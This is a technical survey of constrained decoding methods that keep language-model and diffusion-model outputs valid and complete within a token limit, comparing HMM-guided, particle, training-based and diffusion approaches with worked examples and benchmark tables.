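A budget-aware mask allows a token if at least one complete output can still follow within the token limit, even if the model is unlikely to write that output. Suppose a model has written `{"reply":"`, two tokens remain, and `"}` is a single token. The model gives `The` a probability of 0.6 and `Yes` 0.4. Both leave room for `"}`, so the mask allows both, and sampling returns `{"reply":"The"}` in six runs out of ten. The object is complete, but "The" is useless as an answer, and without a mask the model would rarely have ended the string there.

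### Weighting a token by its chance of completion

Say that the unmasked model writes `"}` with probability 0.05 after `The` and 0.9 after `Yes`. If we ran it many times and kept only the outputs that were complete within the two tokens, the shares would be very different from those under the mask:

| Token | Model's probability | Chance of completing in time | Product | Share of the outputs we keep |
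|---|---|---|---|---|
| `The` | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| `Yes` | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.92 |

These shares belong to the ideal target, which is the model's own distribution conditioned on a complete output within $T$ tokens. Let $h(x)$ be the chance that the model, continuing from the text $x$ without a mask, has a complete output by the limit. The correct probability of the next token $v$ is then

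$$p(v \mid x, \text{complete by } T) = \frac{p(v \mid x)\, h(xv)}{\sum_{w} p(w \mid x)\, h(xw)}.$$

For the end token, the chance is 1 if $x$ is complete and 0 otherwise. The budget-aware mask is the same formula with every nonzero chance rounded up to 1. Alpay and Senturk identify the formula as a Doob h-transform, a standard way to condition a random process on a future event. They also show that the mask's error at one step depends on how much the chance of completion differs between the allowed tokens. If the chance is the same for all of them, it cancels out and the mask is correct.

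The error can also arise without a token limit, as in the earlier example of a format that allows only `a` and `ba`. *Efficient and Asymptotically Unbiased Constrained Decoding for Large Language Models* (Ye, Jain and colleagues, 2025) shows that for any share of invalid outputs, there is some model and some list of valid outputs for which this bias is large. That result is weaker than the paper's claim that the bias is universal.

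The target would also prevent many of the whitespace loops that renormalisation causes. In the earlier example, the model gave a newline 1.5%, an opening brace 0.5% and prose the rest, and the mask raised the newline to 75%. If those probabilities stay fixed and the limit is far away, the target gives the newline only 1.5%, because a newline brings the model no closer to the brace and most unmasked runs that begin with one would still end in prose.

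The target does not always give the best content, however. In the earlier example, a ten-item list didn't fit within the limit, and one run in ten stopped after six items. The target contains only outputs that fit, so it would consist entirely of six-item lists.

In principle, rejection sampling is a simple way to sample from the target. We run the model without a mask, discard the output if it isn't complete in time, and try again. Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) point out in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* that the expected number of runs is one divided by the share of runs that succeed. For the reply, that is 1/0.39, or about 2.6 runs. For the model that prefers prose to JSON, it is about 200, even if every object it starts is complete in time.

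### Why the exact chance is hard to compute

Computing $h$ directly means adding up the probabilities of all the continuations that work. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and ten tokens left, there are about $10^{51}$ possible continuations. *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025) notes that such probabilities are often provably hard even to approximate for models that generate one token at a time.

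The calculation can still be hard with a simpler model. *Tractable Constrained Generation with LL(1) Grammars*, by Maene and Van den Broeck, cites a proof that for context-free grammars in general, it is #P-hard even with a hidden Markov model, a basic kind of text generator. A #P-hard calculation is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are easy to check.

Both results concern the sum of many probabilities. Finding the single most likely complete output is a separate problem. The beam and tree searches that improved the content of TruncProof's outputs compare only the candidates they generate.

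Practical methods therefore estimate $h$, and a bad estimate need not prevent the output from being completed. Asadulaev's theorem for flat formats holds however the engine chooses among the allowed tokens, so the engine can first apply a budget-aware mask and then use the estimate to rank the remaining tokens.

### Hidden Markov models as a stand-in

A hidden Markov model (HMM) is in one of a fixed number of hidden states at each position. The state determines the probabilities of the current token and of the next state, and nothing earlier in the text matters. This makes the sum manageable for a flat format. Let $A_k(z,s)$ be the chance that the text ends in an accepting state when $k$ tokens remain, the HMM is in state $z$ and the automaton is in state $s$. With no tokens left, it is 1 if $s$ is accepting and 0 otherwise. For larger $k$,

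$$A_k(z,s) = \sum_{z'} P(z' \mid z) \sum_{v} P(v \mid z')\, A_{k-1}(z', \delta(s,v)).$$

This calculation works backwards from the accepting states, like the one for completion cost, but it averages over the possible next tokens instead of taking the minimum. The engine pads shorter outputs to full length with end tokens so that they are included.

*Tractable Control for Autoregressive Language Generation* (Zhang, Dang and colleagues, 2023) introduced this approach in a system called GeLaTo. GeLaTo uses an HMM with 4,096 hidden states, trained on text sampled from GPT-2, and multiplies GPT-2's probability for each token by the HMM's estimate. It handles one kind of constraint, a list of words that must appear in the text. *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Kung and colleagues, 2024) introduced GeLaTo's successor, Ctrl-G, which accepts any constraint written as a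 deterministic finite automaton.

Both methods guarantee completion by $T$ if the HMM gives at least one valid output a positive probability at the start. A token after which no completion fits gets weight zero, and some token always has a positive weight. The guarantee holds even if the HMM approximates the model poorly. Suppose its estimates of the chances in the reply example were 0.2 and 0.6. The weights would be 0.12 and 0.24, and `The` would be chosen a third of the time instead of 8%, but every object would still be complete.

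The quality of the text depends on the estimate. As GeLaTo's HMM came to fit GPT-2 better during training, the finished sentences overlapped more with human references. The Ctrl-G paper also shows the effect with a sentence that has to end with "in the park". Guidance, which uses only a mask, produced unrelated words and then attached the phrase, while Ctrl-G produced "A man and a woman are walking in the park".

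For their main experiment, Zhang, Kung and colleagues combined a 7-billion-parameter model, TULU2, with an HMM of 32,768 hidden states and about 2 billion parameters. The task was to continue a story or fill a gap in it while using given phrases, keeping to a word count, or both. Annotators who didn't know the constraints rated the text from 1 to 5. An output counted as satisfactory if it met the constraints and scored above 3.

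| Measure | GPT-4, continuing | Ctrl-G, continuing | GPT-4, filling a gap | Ctrl-G, filling a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met the constraints | 57% | 100% | 36% | 100% |
| Average rating | 4.40 | 4.08 | 3.44 | 3.67 |
| Satisfactory | 56% | 92% | 24% | 79% |

Ctrl-G satisfies the constraints 100% of the time by design, while GPT-4 received them only in its prompt, so the ratings are more informative than the success rates. They suggest that guaranteeing the constraints did little harm to quality, although the extra training on stories that Ctrl-G's base model received may also have helped.

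The HMM adds a moderate amount of time when generating short sentences. With five required words and 16 beams, GeLaTo using a GPT-2 model trained on the task took 41.6 seconds per sentence, compared with 29.3 seconds for the same model without the HMM. Ctrl-G's extra time per token grows with the size of the automaton but not with the length of the text.

Long JSON outputs would be more demanding. For an automaton with 104 states, a limit of 4,000 tokens and 32,768 hidden states, the table of chances has about 13.6 billion entries, whereas the table for completion cost has only 104. Each language model also needs its own HMM, for which Zhang, Kung and colleagues sampled 5 million texts. The HMM has to compress everything that affects the ending into its hidden states. If the number of attendees in an event depends on a detail in a long prompt, the estimate will probably not reflect that detail.

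### A short window for nested formats

Maene and Van den Broeck's method, CTRL-CFG, extends this approach to LL(1) grammars, which TruncProof also uses. With an HMM, computing the exact chance takes only polynomial time if every text has a single parse, as it does in these grammars. But the engine would have to repeat the calculation at every step, and the total time would grow with the cube of the output's length.

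CTRL-CFG therefore looks only $k$ tokens ahead. It estimates the chance that the next $k$ tokens keep the text a valid prefix, using the parser's stack to determine what may follow. Setting $k = 0$ gives the ordinary mask, and a larger $k$ brings the estimate closer to the exact calculation. For a fixed $k$, the running time grows in proportion to the output's length.

This estimate does not measure the chance that the output will be complete by $T$. In the reply example, nearly any token is legal inside a string, so the chance of remaining valid is close to 1 after both `The` and `Yes`, and the weights barely change. A number that keeps repeating the digit 3 also remains valid. The window helps when the model is likely to break the grammar soon. After a newline, the model that prefers prose has only a 2% chance of writing a legal token. If that chance is 95% after an opening brace, a window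 of one token reduces the newline's share from 75% to about 6%.

Maene and Van den Broeck tested CTRL-CFG on molecules written in SMILES, a text notation for chemical structures. They used Gemma 4 E2B and an HMM with 512 hidden states for each of three classes of molecule. At equal diversity, CTRL-CFG with a window of four produced as many valid molecules as a Gemma model about twice the size under an ordinary mask, and ran 8.3% faster. Chemistry software checked validity, and some strings that follow the SMILES grammar are not valid molecules, so the test measures content quality more than termination.

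### Learning from earlier samples

Grammar-Aligned Decoding, which Park and colleagues introduced in 2024, needs no second model. Its algorithm, ASAp, starts by assuming that every allowed token leads to a complete output with probability 1, so the first run uses the ordinary mask. After each run, ASAp lowers its estimates for the prefixes it passed through by the probability the model gave to forbidden tokens along the way.

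If outputs that miss the limit count as invalid in the reply example, a first run through `The` would lower its estimate from 1 to 0.05. In the next run, the weights would be 0.03 for `The` and 0.4 for `Yes`, so `The` would have a 7% share. A single run through `Yes` would then correct its estimate to 0.9, and the shares would be exact.

Real formats have far more paths to explore. According to *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025), ASAp can take thousands of samples before it starts to converge. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) explains that ASAp works well when a few errors account for most of the probability of invalid output. When there are many errors, ASAp has to find each one separately, and the number of possible errors grows exponentially with the length of the output.

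ASAp estimates a probability that does not account for a token limit, so the method does not address whether the output is complete by $T$. Counting cutoffs as invalid, as in the example, would make completion more likely as the estimates improve, but guaranteeing it would still require a budget-aware mask.

### Weighted particles

At every step, the decoder adds up the model's probabilities for all allowed tokens so that it can renormalise them, then discards the sum. The sum is useful because a small one means the mask has forced the model away from what it would normally write. Multiplying the sums over a whole run gives a weight that corrects the bias. In the reply example under a budget-aware mask, the first sum is 1 whichever word is chosen. After that, only `"}` is allowed, so the second sum is the probability of `"}`, and the weight is 0.05 for `The` and 0.9 for `Yes`.

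In DISC, a method by Ye and colleagues, the weight is the probability of accepting a finished output. DISC applies to lists of permitted outputs, such as a product catalogue, so every output is complete if the length limit covers the longest entry. The accepted outputs follow the target distribution exactly, but the method needs as many attempts on average as rejection sampling. DISC therefore stops after a set number of failures, generates a fresh batch and picks one output according to the weights. This fallback introduces a small bias.

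Particle methods apply the weights during generation. Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, brought the technique to large language models and put its cost at about that of beam search. The decoder extends several partial texts, called particles, side by side:

1. It adds one token to each particle under the mask.
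2. It multiplies each particle's weight by the sum for that step.
3. It draws a new set of particles in proportion to the weights, so promising texts multiply and poor ones disappear.

With ten particles in the reply example, we would expect about six to start with `The` and four with `Yes`. Their total weights would be 0.3 and 3.6, which gives the correct 8% and 92%. With only three particles, there is about a 22% chance that all of them would start with `The`, and reweighting could not then recover `Yes`.

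The particles' weights can also include checks too slow to run on every possible token, such as executing part of a program. Loula and colleagues tested particles on Python code, SQL queries, planning goals and molecules. They report that small open models outperformed models more than eight times larger, and that the best methods produced outputs closer to the target distribution.

Their decoder uses an ordinary mask, so it doesn't guarantee completion by $T$, but the weights can make completion more likely. A particle that writes newlines while the model gives 98% of its probability to prose loses 98% of its weight at each step and soon disappears. But if the model gives nearly all of its probability to more newlines or digits, the sum stays close to 1 and the particle survives. This may explain why GenLM, their software, still had invalid outputs in the earlier JSON test at 120 tokens.

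Dang and colleagues close this gap by generating the particles under their budget-aware mask, so every particle is complete by the limit. A second version also weights the tokens with an HMM. They report that on function calls, keyword sentences and SQL, both versions need significantly fewer particles than an ordinary mask to approach the target.

The second version works best with a deterministic automaton, because in a nondeterministic one the HMM calculation counts a text once for every path that accepts it. With the pattern `x? x? x?`, for instance, a single x would get three times its proper weight.

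### Training the model under the mask

Beams and particles add computation to every request. GrammarRL, the method of Tuccio and colleagues, does the extra computation during training instead. For each training input, the model generates three sampled outputs and one beam-search output under the mask. A frozen copy of the original model then scores all four without the mask. One part of the score is the output's average log-probability per token, which is low when the mask forced the model to choose unlikely tokens. Because probability alone favours generic answers, the score also measures how well the frozen model can reconstruct the input from the output. Training then raises the probability of outputs that score higher than the others in their group.

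Across three tasks and three sizes of Llama model, greedy decoding improved by 9.8 points on average on scales of 0 to 100. Tuccio and colleagues also compared the 1-billion-parameter model with methods that do their extra work during generation. The table gives results for translation into sign glosses and for extracting names into JSON, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Method | Generation cost | Glosses (BLEU) | Names (F1) |
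|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy under the mask | 1× | 0.339 | 0.434 |
| Beam search, three beams | about 3× | 0.380 | 0.586 |
| Weighted samples, ten | about 10× | 0.302 | 0.511 |
| Particles, ten | about 10× | 0.236 | 0.578 |
| GrammarRL, greedy | 1× after training | 0.554 | 0.577 |

On glosses, the weighted samples and the particles did worse than plain greedy decoding. This seems to contradict Loula and colleagues, whose tests were different. Ten particles may be too few for a format with 16,120 glosses, and the weights included checks designed for this comparison. GrammarRL did not always do better than the other methods. On a third task, assigning topics to research abstracts, weighted samples scored 0.442 and GrammarRL 0.400. With the 8-billion-parameter model, beam search without the training scored 0.857 on names, compared with 0.787 for GrammarRL.

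GrammarRL does not address completion by $T$. Its score is an average per token, so it does not penalize long outputs, and the trained model still runs under an ordinary mask. Adding a budget-aware mask after training would guarantee completion, because training changes only the model's probabilities. The method requires another round of training for every new grammar, which rules it out for a service where each developer submits a different schema.

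## Models that fill a fixed number of positions

All the engines described so far assume that a model writes from left to right. Diffusion language models instead start from a row of blank positions and fill them in any order, so a closing brace can appear before the value it follows. The developer sets the length of the row in advance, and the model can't add positions later. To keep the output valid, an engine has to check whether the model can still fill the remaining blanks so that the whole row parses.

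Research papers call a blank position "masked", which has nothing to do with the mask of allowed tokens.

### Several tokens in one pass

In each pass, the model predicts a probability distribution for every blank position. It draws a token for each, keeps the few it is most confident about and blanks the rest again. If the text is shorter than the row, end tokens fill the remaining positions. Many systems divide the row into blocks of, for example, 32 positions and finish one block before starting the next, but they can fill the positions within a block in any order.

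With 256 positions and 128 passes, the model fills two positions per pass. Fewer passes save time but cause more errors, because the model draws the tokens in each pass independently. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (Dang and Ermon, 2026) gives the example of a two-character number that may be either `1.` or `.1`. A full stop is legal in both positions, so the model can draw it twice and produce `..`. Masking each position separately wouldn't prevent this.

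Filling more positions per pass can make a model break the grammar far more often. In *Lookahead-Then-Verify*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested Dream-7B, an open diffusion model, on JSON tasks with rows of 256 positions. Without constraints, 97.4% of its outputs followed the grammar when it filled one position per pass, but only 7.8% did when it filled 16.

### A gap of one position

Take a format whose only field, `a`, holds a string. The row so far contains `{"a":`, then one blank, then `"}`. The value still needs its opening quotation mark and, unless the string is empty, some text. If the gap could hold any number of tokens, `"hello` would fit. With exactly one position, the answer depends on the schema and the vocabulary:

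| Strings the schema allows | Relevant tokens | Does a filling of any length exist? | Does a filling of one position exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any, including empty | `"` and `x` | yes | yes, `"` |
| At least one character | `"` and `x` | yes | no |
| At least one character | `"`, `x` and `"x` | yes | yes, `"x` |

The second row of the table is a dead end. A longer row would not help, because the extra blanks would come after the closing brace and the gap would still be one position wide. The first row can still become valid output, but only with an empty string, because the model placed the closing quotation mark too early.

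### DINGO: the most probable filling

For flat formats, Suresh, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *DINGO*, find the most probable legal filling of a block without trying every combination of tokens. Let $v_i(t)$ be the model's probability for token $t$ at position $i$, and let $W_i(s)$ be the highest probability of any $i$ tokens that take the automaton from its current state to state $s$. At the start of the block, $W_0$ is 1 for the current state and 0 for all others. After that,

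$$W_i(s) = \max_{s'} \left( W_{i-1}(s') \cdot \max_{t:\,\delta(s',t)=s} v_i(t) \right).$$

The engine also records which token and which previous state gave each maximum. At the end of the block, it takes the most probable live state (one from which some text leads to an accepting state) and follows the records back to recover the tokens. If a position will stay blank after this pass, the engine lets it lead to any state that a single token could reach, so each blank stands for exactly one token.

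Suppose that the automaton for `{"n":42}` has read `{"n":` and the block has two positions left. The model gives `4` a probability of 0.8 and `42` 0.2 at the first position, and `2` 0.7, `2}` 0.2 and `}` 0.1 at the second. The six combinations are:

| Tokens | Resulting text | Probability | Last state |
|---|---|---|---|
| `4`, `2` | `{"n":42` | 0.56 | live |
| `4`, `2}` | `{"n":42}` | 0.16 | accepting |
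| `42`, `2` | `{"n":422` | 0.14 | live |
| `4`, `}` | `{"n":4}` | 0.08 | accepting |
| `42`, `2}` | `{"n":422}` | 0.04 | accepting |
| `42`, `}` | `{"n":42}` | 0.02 | accepting |

DINGO picks the first, which lacks its closing brace. Its theorem guarantees only a valid prefix. Suresh and colleagues chose this condition so that a later block can continue the text, but nothing follows the last block. If the last block must end in an accepting state, the engine picks the second row and returns `{"n":42}`. This requires no extra calculation because $W$ already covers both states.

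The stricter condition requires two other changes. First, the automaton has to accept end tokens after a complete output, or every output would need to fill the row exactly. Second, an earlier block may end only in a state from which the output can be completed in no more tokens than the later blocks have positions, which is the same check a budget-aware mask makes. Otherwise, there may be no way to fill the last block that the automaton accepts.

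In the published tests, DINGO did better than its theorem guarantees. All its outputs parsed, on JSON and on symbolic maths problems, with four models. Without constraints, 18% to 91% of the JSON outputs parsed, and with an ordinary mask applied position by position, 23% to 80% did. Suresh and colleagues attribute the result with the ordinary mask partly to its ensuring only a valid prefix, but DINGO's theorem also guarantees only a valid prefix. DINGO more likely succeeded because it scores whole blocks. The JSON tests used a single block of 128 positions, and if the model gives a high probability to the object ending well before that, the most probable filling will usually include the ending.

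On the maths problems, correctness improved much less than validity. For the base version of Dream-7B, the share of outputs that parsed rose from 41% with the ordinary mask to 100%, while the share of correct answers rose from 21% to 23%.

### Sampling only complete outputs

The sampler that Dang and Ermon published in July 2026 requires an accepting state at the last position. It also draws at random from all the complete outputs instead of always returning the most probable one. It first works backwards through the row. Let $B_i(s)$ be the probability that tokens drawn independently for all the positions after $i$ take the automaton from state $s$ to an accepting state. At the last position, $B_L(s)$ is 1 for accepting states and 0 for the others. For earlier positions,

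$$B_{i-1}(s) = \sum_t v_i(t)\, B_i(\delta(s,t)).$$

The sampler then draws the tokens from left to right, giving token $t$ the weight $v_i(t)\,B_i(\delta(s,t))$. This calculation resembles the one with a hidden Markov model in the previous section but needs no second model, because the diffusion model's predictions within one pass are independent of each other. In the example with two positions, the complete outputs have a total probability of 0.30. The sampler returns `{"n":42}` in 60% of cases, `{"n":4}` in 27% and `{"n":422}` in 13%.

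After each draw, the model keeps some of the tokens and blanks the others again. The kept tokens come from a complete valid row, so there is at least one valid way to fill the remaining blanks. By induction, the final row is valid whichever tokens the model keeps. This requires only that some valid output fits the row at the start, which the engine can check in advance because $B_0$ of the starting state is zero if none does.

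Sampling is "exact" only within each pass, where the sampler draws from the model's predictions for that pass, restricted to valid rows. It does not reproduce the model's overall distribution over valid outputs, which Dang and Ermon call intractable to sample from exactly. With a nondeterministic automaton, even the draw within a pass is approximate because of the multiple counting described in the previous section, though the output is still always valid.

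On a benchmark of function calls in JSON, Dream-7B followed the schema in 86.7% of cases with greedy decoding and in 31.2% with sampling at temperature 1. The sampler raised both to 100%. The share of correct calls rose from 63.9% to 71.5% with greedy decoding and from 22.3% to 69.0% with sampling. The remaining errors were in the content of the calls, such as a location given as "Yosemite National Park, Mariposa, CA" where the benchmark expected "Mariposa, CA".

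Working through the row one position at a time more than doubled the running time. Dang and Ermon therefore sample the automaton's state in the middle of the row first, which makes the two halves independent, and then split each half the same way. This takes about 8 rounds for 256 positions and adds 4% to the running time.

### Nested formats and gaps of any length

Both methods need a finite automaton, so neither handles general JSON or program code. *Constrained Decoding of Diffusion LLMs with Context-Free Grammars* (Mündler, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) covers these formats by comparing two sets of texts. The first set contains every text the grammar allows, and the second contains every text the current row could become. The row can be completed if the two sets have a text in common. For a row made of `{"a":`, a gap and `"}`, the second set contains every text that starts with `{"a":`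 and ends with `"}`. A small finite automaton describes this set by reading the first piece, looping on any text and then reading the second piece.

The texts that the grammar allows and the automaton accepts form a context-free language, and a standard construction gives a grammar for it. For every symbol A in the original grammar and every pair of automaton states p and q, the new grammar has a symbol (p, A, q) for the texts that A can produce and that take the automaton from p to q. A rule A → B C becomes (p, A, r) → (p, B, q) (q, C, r) for every possible middle state q. The engine then marks the productive symbols, using a procedure like the one for finding rules that never finish. A completion exists if the start symbol is marked for a path from the first state to an accepting state. The number of rules can grow with the cube of the number of states, so the engine creates them only as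 the marking reaches them.

This check doesn't account for the number of positions. The loop in the automaton accepts a text of any length, so the check is slightly too permissive, as Mündler and colleagues acknowledge. It accepts all three rows of the table for `{"a":`, including the dead end. Zhang and colleagues give an example from C in which a single blank separates `for (` and `)`. The check accepts the closing parenthesis even though a `for` statement needs two semicolons in the blank, which no token can supply unless the vocabulary contains `;;`.

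In principle, a chain that allows exactly as many tokens as there are blanks could replace the loop. A finite automaton would still recognize the second set, so the same construction would give the exact answer. But a row with 200 blanks would add about 200 states, and the engine's grammar works on lexical units, which don't correspond to tokens.

Mündler and colleagues instead repair failed runs. If the engine rejects 100 proposals or the run reaches 256 tokens unfinished, the engine takes a completion from the marked symbols and inserts it without asking the model. The table gives averages over four diffusion models that wrote C++ functions:

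| Method | Follows the grammar | Passes the tests |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 26.0% | 6.7% |
| Check only | 42.1% | 8.1% |
| Check and inserted completion | 99.5% | 8.7% |

The inserted text makes more than half of all outputs valid but adds only 0.6 percentage points to the share that works. The text is an arbitrary legal ending, and its length may differ from the number of blanks it replaces.

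### LAVE: testing a few concrete fillings

Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem of gap width in their engine, LAVE, by filling the gaps for real. When the model proposes a token, the engine does the following:

1. It takes the part of the row up to the last filled position, which may contain blanks.
2. It draws ten different fillings for those blanks from the model's current predictions, with one token per blank.
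3. A parser checks whether any of the ten resulting texts is a valid prefix.
4. If one is, the engine accepts the proposed token and stores that text. If none is, it rejects the token and the model proposes another.

The engine accepts a token only after finding a filling of exactly the right width, so accepted tokens are safe. It can wrongly reject a token, though, because ten draws may miss every valid filling. To estimate how often this happens, Zhang and colleagues blanked about a fifth of the tokens in the opening parts of correct C++ programs. Ten draws included a valid filling in 98.1% of cases for Dream-7B and 97.3% for LLaDA-8B. They note that this result is not a formal guarantee, and that weaker models or harder grammars may need more draws.

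After five consecutive rejections, LAVE's engine copies the stored text into the row. If that text has no blanks left to fill, the engine also adds one more token that the parser allows. Dang and Ermon object that methods that propose and reject tokens can't guarantee a valid output within a finite number of attempts. LAVE's recovery step partly answers this objection because it always makes progress, but the row may still run out of positions before the text is complete.

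The table shows the share of first attempts that followed the grammar, as a range over four models:

| Output | No constraint | Mündler and colleagues' check | LAVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSON | 85.4–89.9% | 92.1–94.9% | 99.0–99.7% |
| C++ | 74.2–79.9% | 86.1–93.8% | 90.9–97.0% |
| Java | 69.5–82.3% | not tested | 90.9–93.3% |
| Go | 55.5–78.7% | not tested | 89.3–96.5% |
| Molecules (SMILES) | 62.3–74.0% | 93.7–96.4% | 96.6–99.4% |

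The middle column apparently excludes inserted completions. With them, Mündler and colleagues report 100% on JSON. One failed C++ run stopped with a single blank left, where the program still needed a variable name, a closing parenthesis and a semicolon. An inserted completion would have made the program parse.

LAVE added little to the running time in most tests. Its effect on content depends on how much the model gets wrong without it. With one token per pass, Dream-7B gave the exact reference answer in 54.8% of the JSON tasks with or without LAVE.

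### Valid prefixes at the end of the row

Zhang and colleagues examined every invalid output from LAVE and found that each had run to the maximum length. They attribute this to repetition, such as whitespace or newlines that fill the remaining positions, similar to the loops in ordinary models. Repetition does occur in diffusion models. When they forced the models to write strictly from left to right under an ordinary mask, one run repeated the same `if` statement up to the last position. In this setup, only 66.3% of LLaDA-8B's C++ outputs followed the grammar, compared with 74.2% without constraints.

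But reaching the maximum length shows only that the output was cut off. A correct program longer than 256 tokens would also be cut off, and Zhang and colleagues blame the Java failures on the length of typical Java programs. They don't report how many failures were loops and how many were long programs.

The problem also grows when the model fills many positions at once. With 16 tokens per pass, LAVE raised the share of valid JSON from 7.8% to 76.3%. If the error analysis covers these runs too, almost a quarter of them filled every position without completing the JSON.

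Zhang and colleagues define a reliable constraint without reference to the maximum length, following most work on ordinary models, and suggest combining LAVE with existing methods against repetition. Such methods would make loops rarer but could not rule out a cutoff, which a check on the remaining token budget could do. If the last filled position is number $r$ in a row of $L$, all later positions are blank, so the model has $L - r$ tokens left, just as an ordinary model would. LAVE could accept a filling only if the text can be completed with at most $L - r$ more tokens, using the kind of estimate that TruncProof computes for nested formats, and apply the same test to the token that the recovery step adds. The stored text would then always have an ending that fits in the row.
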